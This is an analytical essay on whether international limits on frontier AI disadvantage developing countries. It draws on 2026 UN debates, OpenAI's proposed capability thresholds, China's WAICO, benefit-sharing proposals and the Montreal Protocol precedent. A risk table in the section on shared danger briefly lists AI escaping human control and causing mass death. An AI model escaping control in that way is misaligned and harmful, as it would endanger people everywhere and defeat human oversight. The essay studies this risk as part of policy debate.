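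Pakistan already supported limits a year before the executives' appeal, when its defence minister told the Council that AI must not become a tool of coercion or a "technological monopoly" and that states should prohibit uses without meaningful human control (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI*, 2025). In November 2026 Pakistan again asked for guardrails and insisted that only humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons (Geo News, *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race*, 2026). Most of its firm demands concern weapons, and military restraint suits Pakistan because it has a larger and richer rival next door. None of its statements shows how it would vote on a cap for civilian training.

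Nigeria gave the bluntest answer. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He was objecting to general fear of AI more than to any particular rule. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, he acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war but stressed what it could do for health, schools, farming and productivity.

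Shettima's argument is weaker against frontier limits than it sounds. Dunya News cites an IMF estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years, or roughly 0.4% a year, in the right conditions. The World Bank is far more hopeful and speaks of a century's development in a decade, but only for countries that fix their electricity, internet connections and skills. Slowing frontier AI would not stop Nigeria from fixing these or using the models that already exist. Nigeria would lose something if future models turned out to be much better at, say, diagnosing disease. Shettima's argument is stronger against a domestic law, copied from abroad, that made Nigerian start-ups apply for licences.

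The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Council that developing countries could not be reduced to using technology from elsewhere and should not simply receive standards they had no proper part in creating. In the General Assembly, the country's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed fund for building skills. She also linked AI infrastructure to minerals, including cobalt. South Africa's Ronald Lamola likewise tied an African role in AI rules to the continent's minerals, and wanted more of the processing done in Africa.

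The minerals give these two countries something to bargain with, as Congo's limits on cobalt exports showed. But a threat to withhold cobalt would worry carmakers more than Anthropic or OpenAI, so it probably won't get Congo a say in frontier AI rules.

Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, spoke from more direct experience, because his country hosts one of Asia's largest clusters of new data centres. According to Prokerala, he said developing countries must be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", and should not supply the water, energy and land while the main profits go elsewhere. The American chip-licensing list of November supports his complaint about where decisions are made, although it had nothing to do with slowing frontier AI.

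Barbados's complaint was the most purely about having a say in the rules. In the passage that drew attention, Mia Mottley asked only that every state get the chance to shape them, and did not ask for chips or exemptions. Barbados has since been chosen to host the November meeting of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which gives it a small place in the process but no vote over frontier companies. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, was more interested in practical help and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

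Some replies fit the ladder-pulling charge poorly. Javier Milei, Argentina's president, also rejected early regulation, but he objected to governments' power over inventors in general and would presumably dislike an Argentine licence as much as a foreign one. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention on AI, and his foreign minister also signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. Liberia's ambassador told the Security Council that it should not wait for a collapse before acting, and warned against both too much regulation and too little.

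The responses range from Nigeria's refusal to Turkey's impatience for a treaty, with most speakers in between asking for influence and access. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, but reporters quoted perhaps a dozen of them. Apart from Dar, few of those quoted addressed the slowdown itself. Their speeches are good evidence that developing countries want a say in the rules, but fairly poor evidence of which limits they would accept. Neither giving a speech nor signing the Call commits a country to anything.

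Kenya and South Africa each wanted frontier models under control and complained about who controls them. South Africa signed on 21 September and asked for an African stake in the rules three days later. Its government evidently saw no conflict between the two positions.

### From 20 governments to six

Fewer governments backed the next text, a declaration on AI safety and security that leaders and companies agreed in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first government signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. No African government, including those of Kenya and South Africa, was on the list, nor was any from South Asia or Latin America. Four civil society groups and ten companies also signed. The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral,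 all have their headquarters in rich countries. The declaration remains open to other signatories.

In Paris, the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold test methods and results. A small testing institute in Nairobi could use that repository free, a benefit that requires little of the leaders. But companies must meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. A country with no such authority would in practice rely on the judgement of authorities in Paris or Ottawa.

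Dar had warned about a handful of companies or capitals, and the framework involved ten companies and six governments. That does not mean anyone kept the others out. Voluntary declarations often begin with the keenest governments, and a short text among a few can grow into a wider agreement. But if the framework becomes a condition for selling models or buying chips before more developing countries join, the complaint that they lack a voice will be very hard to answer.

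### Why the companies' support feeds suspicion

The executives who asked for a slowdown run leading AI companies. A slowdown would give those companies more time to earn money from their current models and less need to spend on new ones. If regulators adopted common tests, they would probably draw on methods that the companies' own staff had developed. None of this shows bad faith, and Perspektif reports that the companies disagreed about slowing down. But a minister in Pakistan or Nigeria has good reason to ask who would gain from a slowdown.

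The American order of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most advanced models, had also shown how gatekeeping might work. People in rich countries shared the fear. In *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), the European AI Forum, an industry group, demanded an immediate summit on Europe's technological independence. A memo from Uppsala University describes a bad choice for countries without frontier models, which can either adopt foreign systems that someone may withhold, or hold back and risk falling irreversibly behind. Pakistan's anxiety needs no special explanation if Germany and Sweden face the same choice.

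The companies can reply that a limit on the most capable models would apply to their own models first. OpenAI made the fullest proposal of this kind on 30 November, in a post signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, sets out its two principles. The first is that developers should agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with limits that loosen as safety methods and people's own capabilities improve. The second is that a developer should show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each new capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that the standards must be shared because careful companies would otherwise fall behind reckless ones.

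They propose to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in a test text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on intelligence would set a minimum allowed perplexity.

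For a latecomer, this limit has an advantage over a compute threshold, because a weak model would stay within it however much compute went into training. But perplexity is hard to compare between models because it depends on how each one splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give a whole text the same probability, but the second splits it into twice as many tokens. If the first has a perplexity of 64, the second has a perplexity of 8, though they predict the text equally well. Developers in countries with their own scripts often design their own tokenizers, so they would need a corrected score. The choice of test text also matters, since a model trained mainly on Hindi may do badly on English code.

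Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist whose essay inspired the proposal, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Faisal notes that OpenAI's published scores also come from its private code, so outsiders cannot check them. Without a public test, an Indian developer could not work out how close it was to OpenAI's threshold, though it can do so with a compute threshold.

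Altman and Brockman also did not name a first threshold, a timetable, a way to enforce the limits or any role for governments. Two months earlier, Altman had told the Security Council that self-regulation was not enough. A pact among frontier companies would be the least inclusive arrangement proposed so far, since even Finland would have no seat. Amodei published detailed proposals for legislation the same day. They would leave the decision with lawmakers, but an American law would give Barbados no more of a voice than a company pact would.

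OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September for safety reviews, and Amodei said Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next generation by at least six weeks. If Chinese developers kept going, six weeks would use up more than a quarter of the roughly five-month lead that American models had in July. That is a real sacrifice, and it counts against the idea that the whole campaign is a trick to stay ahead. But it is a modest one, because a company can keep improving and selling its current models during a voluntary delay and can end the delay whenever it likes.

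A delay of that length does next to nothing for a distant latecomer. Training Grok 4 took about 670 times as much compute as Sarvam's largest model. If Sarvam's runs grew 4.6-fold a year while the frontier stood still for six weeks, they would grow by a factor of

4.6^(6/52) ≈ 1.19

and the gap would shrink from about 670 times to about 560. The companies that could use a short pause to catch up are the ones just behind, in California and Beijing. Only a limit that lasted for years would give an Indian or Brazilian developer much of an opening.

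The thresholds could also work against latecomers over time. The leaders would reach each one first, with the largest safety teams, and would help decide what counts as proof. A developer arriving five years later would have to meet that standard with far fewer people, though the work might take far fewer resources by then if the leaders had published their methods. OpenAI's proposal leaves open whether latecomers would find the standard harder or easier to meet, so a latecomer would be wise to ask for publication as a condition.

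### Washington's refusal

The United States rejected international controls at the Council meeting and described itself as the leader in frontier superintelligence, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). President Trump had dismissed worries about AI's risks as a "hoax".

The US president's refusal to support a global regime that week is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that safety limits are an American scheme to keep rivals down. The suspicion could still hold for the American companies, which wanted such a regime.

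The US refusal to accept shared limits does little to help developing countries, because the US government also decides who may buy advanced chips, and it tightened those rules in November. Brazil and Malaysia therefore face restrictions on compute without the benefits a negotiated regime might have given them in exchange, such as a voice in the standards or promised access. A treaty without the United States could not slow most of the frontier, and it would widen the gap because its members would limit themselves while the leading companies carried on.

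### China's offer

China took the opposite position and did not join the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council about powers that use their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony", and said AI should be a shared asset and not a game for rich countries. He wanted more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies. His was the only speech of the session that came close to the hostile version of the ladder-pulling charge, although China has the second-best models in the world.

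Xi Jinping had made the case for open-source AI to BRICS leaders in New Delhi earlier in September. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) contrasts this with India's wish for a path between Washington and Beijing. In their declaration, the leaders asked for access to AI but did not propose any restraint on frontier development.

The institutional part of China's offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and his government suggested putting its headquarters there. Its stated aims were to cooperate on innovation, close the gap between countries and coordinate governance. Li's proposal left the membership, budget and voting rules to later talks with interested countries. Dar called Pakistan a founding member in his Security Council speech and praised the initiative as a concrete step towards AI "for good, and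 for all".

Those aims describe a body for cooperation. They include no power to inspect a training run or stop a company, and WAICO could hardly impose such a power on American developers, which its members do not control. The institution envisioned in the Finnish and Norwegian appeal would verify what developers do, so WAICO is not an alternative to it, and a country could sensibly belong to both. A better test of WAICO would be whether it can enforce rules on Chinese companies, because Fu himself asked for public oversight of the industry.

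Resources are the harder problem. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, put private AI investment in China in 2025 at $12.4 billion, less than a twentieth of the American figure. They also cite an online directory that lists about 369 data centres in China, 4,438 in the United States and 260 in all of Africa. Both comparisons understate China's resources. The first leaves out state money, and the second counts data centres regardless of size and may miss many Chinese ones. Still, Chinese companies don't have enough advanced chips for their own customers, so for some years China will probably find it much easier to give other countries models and training courses than computing power.

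Open-weight models would leave a ministry fairly independent of Beijing, but Xi's speech does not oblige Alibaba or Moonshot to release the weights of their next models. A country that also rents a Chinese cloud, buys Huawei chips and trains its engineers on Chinese software would find it about as hard to switch suppliers as a customer of Amazon and Nvidia does.

Pakistan has faced a similar situation with nuclear power. The Nuclear Suppliers Group never gave it the waiver that India received, and China built all six of its working power reactors. This gave Pakistan electricity that the group's rules would otherwise have denied it, but left it with a single supplier. Few people in Karachi would say the arrangement was a bad one, though importing reactors has not made Pakistan an exporter of them, as it did South Korea.

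Cai and Guan offer a fair test that applies equally to Chinese and American agreements. They want contracts with outside partners to include clauses against lock-in, and they argue that inclusion depends more on "capability provision" than on representation, by which they mean enabling countries to evaluate models, regulate what they buy, build datasets and get computing power. A Chinese agreement would pass if it let a customer move its data and models to another company's machines and trained local staff to run them, but would fail if the software worked properly only on Huawei chips.

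Their preference for capability over seats in decision-making suits a country that can supply capability but would rather not share decisions. Mottley and Wagner asked for a seat, and they may be right to, because someone has to decide how much capability a country receives, and a government without a vote has to accept that decision.

Cai and Guan also doubt that the Global South will act as one bloc, and the September replies support that doubt. They class most African Union members as putting development first. That description fits Nigeria, but Kenya and South Africa, also members, signed an appeal for mandatory testing. Cai and Guan expect looser alliances on particular issues, such as affordable compute, open models and data in local languages. In the Uppsala memo's more ambitious idea, mid-sized economies would pool their chips, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier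 models of their own. Such a partnership might have room for India or Brazil. Barbados and Bangladesh have much less to contribute, and would again have to wait for others to set the terms on which they could use the models.

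## How defenders of frontier restrictions answer the charge

Defenders of limits can tell the governments that objected in September 2026 that today's thresholds spare nearly all latecomers. They also argue that dangerous AI would harm countries that had no part in building it, that the leaders may get further ahead without limits, and that the leaders could pay latecomers for accepting limits.

### A danger that reaches countries without frontier AI

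African researchers have argued in detail that late-developing countries share the danger. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) describe six risks from systems that leading companies may build within five to ten years, which would match or beat people at economically valuable tasks. They argue that most of these risks would hit the Global South hardest. The last column below is a judgement about how far a limit on frontier models would help.

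| Risk | Why the Global South is exposed | Would a frontier limit help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | Many countries sell cheap labour, which AI could replace | Yes, by delaying the loss |
| Deadlier wars | Most armed conflicts happen there, and foreign powers supply the weapons | Partly, since today's military AI would remain |
| Lasting dictatorship | Courts, regulators and civil society are often weak | Little, since current AI is good enough for surveillance |
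| Manipulation | People trust technology more and have had less schooling | Partly |
| Cultural domination | Developers train models mostly on Western material | No |
| AI that escapes control and causes mass death | No country has a proven defence | Yes, if the limit works |

A country worried about dictatorship or cultural domination has little reason to want a frontier limit. A low cap could even make cultural domination worse by stopping countries from training large models in their own languages.

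The paper is more persuasive on why governments cannot protect their people on their own. They could try to block a dangerous model, but users would get round the block with virtual private networks, and the data centres running it might be abroad. When Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues wrote, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated how anyone was using AI. A country in that position depends on others to limit the danger at its source. The paper advises governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and to form coalitions that press the leading companies and Western countries, but it does not endorse a cap.

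Nigeria's vice president objected in September that fear would cost his country growth, and a rough calculation can test this. The IMF estimate that AI might add 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years implies that a two-year delay would cost at most about 0.8% of income. Suppose the catastrophe would destroy all income. The halt then pays for itself if

cut in the chance of catastrophe > 0.8% ÷ 100% = 0.8 percentage points

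If the chance is 10%, as in the estimates MIRI's researchers cite, a halt would only have to reduce it to 9.2%. If AI instead added four percentage points of growth a year, the delay would cost about 8% of income, and the halt would have to cut the chance by 8 percentage points. Both figures overstate the cost of waiting, because people could keep using existing models during a halt.

A poor country can have good reason to support a halt even if it expects large benefits from AI, provided it thinks the danger is real. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) assumes that a global catastrophe is plausible and refers readers elsewhere for the argument, so it gives a minister who puts the chance near zero no reason to change his mind.

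A minister who accepts that frontier AI is dangerous could still conclude that only the leading countries should stop, since they are creating the danger. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues call it particularly unjust for people in the Global South to die from technology that mainly benefits the North. A defender who wants to bind latecomers too has to show that latecomers could also cause a catastrophe.

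Abungu, Malonza and Adan make part of that case by arguing that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter for three technical reasons and one diplomatic one. Companies could train dangerous models on computers there, and India's National Supercomputing Mission had already built 18 supercomputers when the three wrote. Local developers could also modify powerful open-weight models, and workers there rate answers to teach models how to behave. The diplomatic reason is that developing countries have shaped international rules before, for instance by arguing that public health mattered more than drug patents.

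Latecomers have leverage because a regime with a gap in India or Malaysia might fail. That risk also gives the leading countries a reason to extend their rules to both. A narrow rule would often be enough. Malaysia is much more likely to host a foreign company's dangerous training run than to carry out its own, so inspectors could check very large runs wherever they happen and leave small local developers alone.

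### When a halt would narrow the gap

Defenders of a halt can also argue that latecomers would do worse without one. To test this, compare effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If each side's effective compute grows by a steady factor every year, then

gap after *n* years = gap today × (leaders' growth ÷ latecomer's growth)ⁿ

The table starts from the 670-fold gap in training compute between Grok 4 and Sarvam's larger model, with their methods equally efficient at first. It uses the growth rates from earlier sections, which are 4.6-fold or 2.6-fold a year for compute and threefold for methods.

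| The leaders | The latecomer | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, compute grows 4.6-fold | Compute grows 2.6-fold, same methods | 11,600 times |
| No limit, compute grows 4.6-fold | Compute grows 4.6-fold, same methods | 670 times |
| Compute frozen at Grok 4's level | Compute grows 2.6-fold, same methods | 6 times |
| Compute frozen, but methods improve in secret | Compute grows 2.6-fold, methods stand still | 1,400 times |
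| Ban on new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but Grok 4 stays in use | Trains up to the ban, same methods | 500 times |

A halt therefore narrows the gap if governments set the cap near the frontier and keep it for years, latecomers can still buy chips, and better methods reach everyone. It fails if the cap is low, or if the leaders keep improving their methods and hide them. The fourth row assumes that a latecomer makes no progress of its own, however, which would rarely be true.

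Few late-developing countries could afford even the slower growth rate. Kenya would gain more as a user, because existing models would get cheaper while the best ones stopped improving. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expect the divide between countries to grow as AI becomes more capable. A halt would give schools, power grids and local companies time to catch up.

The gap-narrowing argument is in tension with the argument from shared danger. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites models of competition in which a country that has nearly caught up is more likely to join a race. If more developers reach the cap during a halt, more of them will be ready to race when the halt ends. Defenders who promise latecomers a smaller gap therefore have to explain how governments would keep the larger group of developers safe afterwards.

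### What the leaders could pay, and why they might stop

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three forms. Each has different possible payers, and the leaders could break their promises differently in each.

| Form of sharing | Who might pay | How the leaders could default |
|---|---|---|
| Resources such as chips, data and training | Governments, charities, cloud companies | Stop deliveries or switch off rented chips |
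| Access to finished models | Companies, through lower prices, or governments, through subsidies | Raise prices or cut off users |
| Money from AI profits | Companies, through pledges, or governments, through taxes | Cut the budget or rewrite the pledge |

Chips do most to help a country build its own AI, but they are little use without engineers and electricity. Access to models is cheaper to provide and already widespread, though price still matters. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Money is the most flexible form of help because a government can spend it on chips, models or clinics.

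Leaders have offered only small sums so far. Dennis and colleagues report that the American export bank approved nearly $8 million between 2020 and 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. A later American partnership promised $100 million for training and access. Both amounts are far below the roughly $700 million it costs to rent enough chips for one model-training run the size of Grok 4's.

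The Windfall Clause would raise much more. AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high level, such as a sizable share of the world's output. The promise costs a company little when it is made, since such profits may never come, but a company that did earn them would have an enormous incentive to get out of it. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its non-profit parent, then dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

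Governments have a poor record too. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but only five of 31 donors exceeded that in 2023. Dennis and colleagues conclude that recipients would have reason to doubt new promises, because international commitments, unlike domestic ones, often have no court to enforce them.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a permanent partnership between governments and companies modelled partly on Gavi, which buys vaccines in bulk for poor countries. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes, then buy access to frontier models or pay companies to build suitable ones. It would also help countries with training and infrastructure.

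A bulk buyer could get better terms than Malawi or Nepal alone, and a long contract would be harder for a company to drop than a voluntary discount. But the Collaborative might offer membership only to countries that accept safety rules, and exclude states likely to misuse the technology. Ho and colleagues also doubt that it would help poor people more than ordinary development projects would. Unlike a vaccine, an AI model needs electricity, a connection and someone who can use it.

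*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes including benefit sharing in the founding treaty of an international laboratory. Countries outside the AI race would get a say in development and a share of the results. Their scientists would still have to pass tests of expertise and security before joining, so a member country could have no one working in the laboratory.

### Whether the benefits are a payment or a debt

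These schemes can offer benefits in exchange for restraint. Sastry and colleagues compare this with the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries, roughly speaking, receive payment for their genetic resources. In an AI treaty, a latecomer would receive benefits for agreeing not to build frontier models. India has something to offer because it might build one someday. Chad has almost nothing to offer, so it would receive very little if AI leaders rewarded only restraint.

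Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that Chad has a claim anyway. Both work at Google DeepMind, though the views are their own. Their central claim is that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from technologies as important as advanced AI may become, and they support it with five arguments:

1. People have a right to basic goods such as health and education, and increasingly need technology to get them.
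2. Those who control a powerful technology can often do enormous good at a comparatively small cost, and it would be wrong not to.
3. It is unfair that a person's prospects depend so heavily on where they were born, and technology can reduce that unfairness.
4. Inventors build on knowledge that people everywhere have created, and rely on the work of miners, teachers and many others.
5. The rules of the world economy harm poor countries, so those who gain from the rules should help to put this right.

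The first argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met, but the others still do. An opponent can reply that companies took the risks and did the work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that this may entitle companies to more than others, and deny only that it entitles them to everything. They think the duty to pay often falls first on states and, when states fail, passes to whoever is able to help, including companies and investors.

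If they are right, the leaders are in a weaker bargaining position than the treaty proposals assume. A person who already owes you money cannot fairly demand a favour for repaying it. Leaders who offered medical AI to Chad in return for its signature would be setting a condition on something they already owed. They could still fairly offer benefits beyond what they owe in return for extra restraint.

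Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how the benefits they say are owed should be delivered, and they accept that ordinary markets may sometimes be enough. They also treat a right to benefit as separate from a right to help govern, so a government could meet their standard and still give Barbados no say in how the technology is governed.

### How the Montreal Protocol treated latecomers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted a technology while giving latecomers more time and, later, money. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay compliance by ten years. Rich countries had to end nearly all CFC use by 1996, while developing countries had to freeze theirs in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010.

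China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because they thought the delay it gave developing countries was not enough. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets rose from $160 million for 1991–93 to $965 million for 2024–26. Together they total about $6.2 billion, but donors have given less because some budgets include money left over from earlier ones. By June 2026 the Fund had allocated $4.5 billion to developing countries (Multilateral Fund, *Pioneering environmental change*). In 2025 it approved 286 projects for 101 countries and one global project, at a cost of $138 million (Multilateral Fund, 2025).

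Several rules make it harder for donors to default. Every three years, before governments negotiate the budget, a panel of experts estimates what developing countries need. The latest estimate (TEAP, 2026) came from a team that included members from Argentina, China and Grenada as well as the United States and Australia. Governments examined it in July, ahead of November talks on the 2027–29 budget (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

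Developing countries also help run the Fund. They hold half the seats on its Executive Committee, which Argentina chaired in 2024, according to UNEP. If the committee cannot agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most members from each group, so donors cannot outvote recipients. The treaty also states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on money and technology from rich ones. A country that does not get enough can notify the other parties to the treaty, who must then decide what to do. The country cannot face non-compliance proceedings until they meet.

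Every UN member has joined the treaty, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it originally covered. The worst known breach came after 2012, when factories in eastern China secretly made a banned CFC. Scientists detected it in the air, and emissions fell again after China acted.

A 2016 amendment extended the treaty to HFCs, which replaced many CFCs but warm the climate. It is too early to judge compliance with the amendment. The campaign group EIA (2025) found that 14 of 122 developing countries had reported using more HFCs than their baselines. Eight of the 14 already had approved plans to reduce their HFC use, so a plan and a grant do not guarantee compliance.

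### Why a bargain on AI would be harder

Substitutes made the ozone bargain affordable. Chemical companies could sell other coolants, and a family in Delhi could still buy a refrigerator. The Fund only had to pay for new equipment, chemicals and training. A country that gives up frontier AI may have no substitute for most of the benefits, though narrow systems for reading X-rays or forecasting floods can provide some of them.

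Compensating developing countries for a limit on AI could therefore cost far more than the Multilateral Fund does. Developing countries other than China produce more than $20 trillion a year. If the limit cost them 0.1% of that, full compensation would be over $20 billion a year, about 60 times the fund's current yearly budget.

A grace period is also riskier for AI than for ozone-depleting chemicals. Ozone damage builds up slowly with total emissions, so ten more years of fairly low use by poor countries delayed the recovery but did not prevent it. If a single AI training run could cause a catastrophe, letting latecomers exceed the safe limit for ten years would defeat the purpose of the limit. They could still have extra time for paperwork, audits and inspections, and freedom to train up to the limit. A defender who thinks the danger grows gradually with the number of powerful models could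 offer larger concessions.

The leading countries also had to give up CFCs first, and their companies could profit by selling the substitutes. Under an AI halt, the leaders' companies could at best keep selling their existing models. That makes the leaders' consent harder to win, which gives latecomers one reason to take the offer seriously if a leader ever offers to stop.

### Access, ownership and consent

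Critics reply that having access to AI is different from owning it. If its supplier withdrew, a country would keep its trained engineers, purchased chips without remote controls and downloaded model weights, but it would lose its cloud credits and subscriptions. A ministry that had reorganised its hospitals around a rented model might then be worse off than if it had never had one. Dennis and colleagues warn of this kind of dependence, and the American order of June 2026 showed how suddenly access can end.

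Ownership has drawbacks too, since a poor country's chips become outdated within a few years, while a cloud customer can move to newer ones. The leaders also have a serious reason to withhold the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall them once they are released. The best compromise is probably to let poor countries own copies of the models that testers find safe and give them monitored access to the rest.

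Consent is a harder problem. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading country could first restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread, then offer to ease the restriction in return for a signature. The signing country gets only what it had before. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, likewise place benefit sharing within existing imbalances of power. To judge whether consent is real, one can compare a country's position after refusing with its position before the leading countries acted. If refusing leaves it worse off, it faces a threat rather than an offer.

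By this test the Montreal Protocol contained a threat, because members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI, in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A threat does not automatically make an agreement unjust. Some penalty may be necessary to stop companies from moving to countries without rules. Despite the threat, China and India had enough power to refuse the first ozone deal and get a better one, because they could have wrecked the treaty by making CFCs for more than two billion people.

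Few latecomers could do the same to an AI treaty. China could, and perhaps India, but a small country would need allies. If the leaders win India's support through a separate deal, the remaining countries will have much less bargaining power. They would do better to negotiate together, as Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues recommend, and to do so while the leaders still need their data centres, workers and markets.

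### Design features that would answer each version

A regime could meet much of the charge through its design, though some features would cost money or safety.

| Version of the charge | Features that would answer it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is a cover | Limits bind the leaders first and their allies equally, and regulators publish their evidence | Low, though some evidence about weapons must stay secret |
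| The rule fixes the ranking | The cap is high enough for latecomers to catch up, safe methods are public, and the limit ends on a set date unless members renew it | More developers near the frontier |
| Latecomers lack a voice | Changes need majorities of both leaders and latecomers, and the regime pays for latecomers' own experts | Slower decisions |
| Latecomers become dependent | Leaders pay in advance and share chips, skills and safe models that they cannot withdraw | Money, and some risk of misuse |

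The features that give latecomers a voice are the best value, because voting rules and a few dozen salaries would cost almost nothing compared with a frontier data centre. To avoid dangerous delays, a small technical body could tighten a cap immediately, but the change would lapse after a few months unless both groups approved it.

The ranking is harder to address because a high cap and public methods help careless developers as well as careful ones. If tests showed that the safe limit was far below the frontier, the leaders would have to stop using their most dangerous old models too, or pay latecomers a large share of the income from them. Otherwise the rule would pull up the ladder even if everyone meant well.

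The other difficult case is the leaders defaulting on their payments, because a strict cap cannot lapse whenever a payment is late. The leaders could deposit several years of payments with a neutral institution, which would keep paying latecomers if the leaders stopped contributing. That would protect latecomers' income for a while but not their access to models, so latecomers should also ask for chips and safe model weights before they sign.
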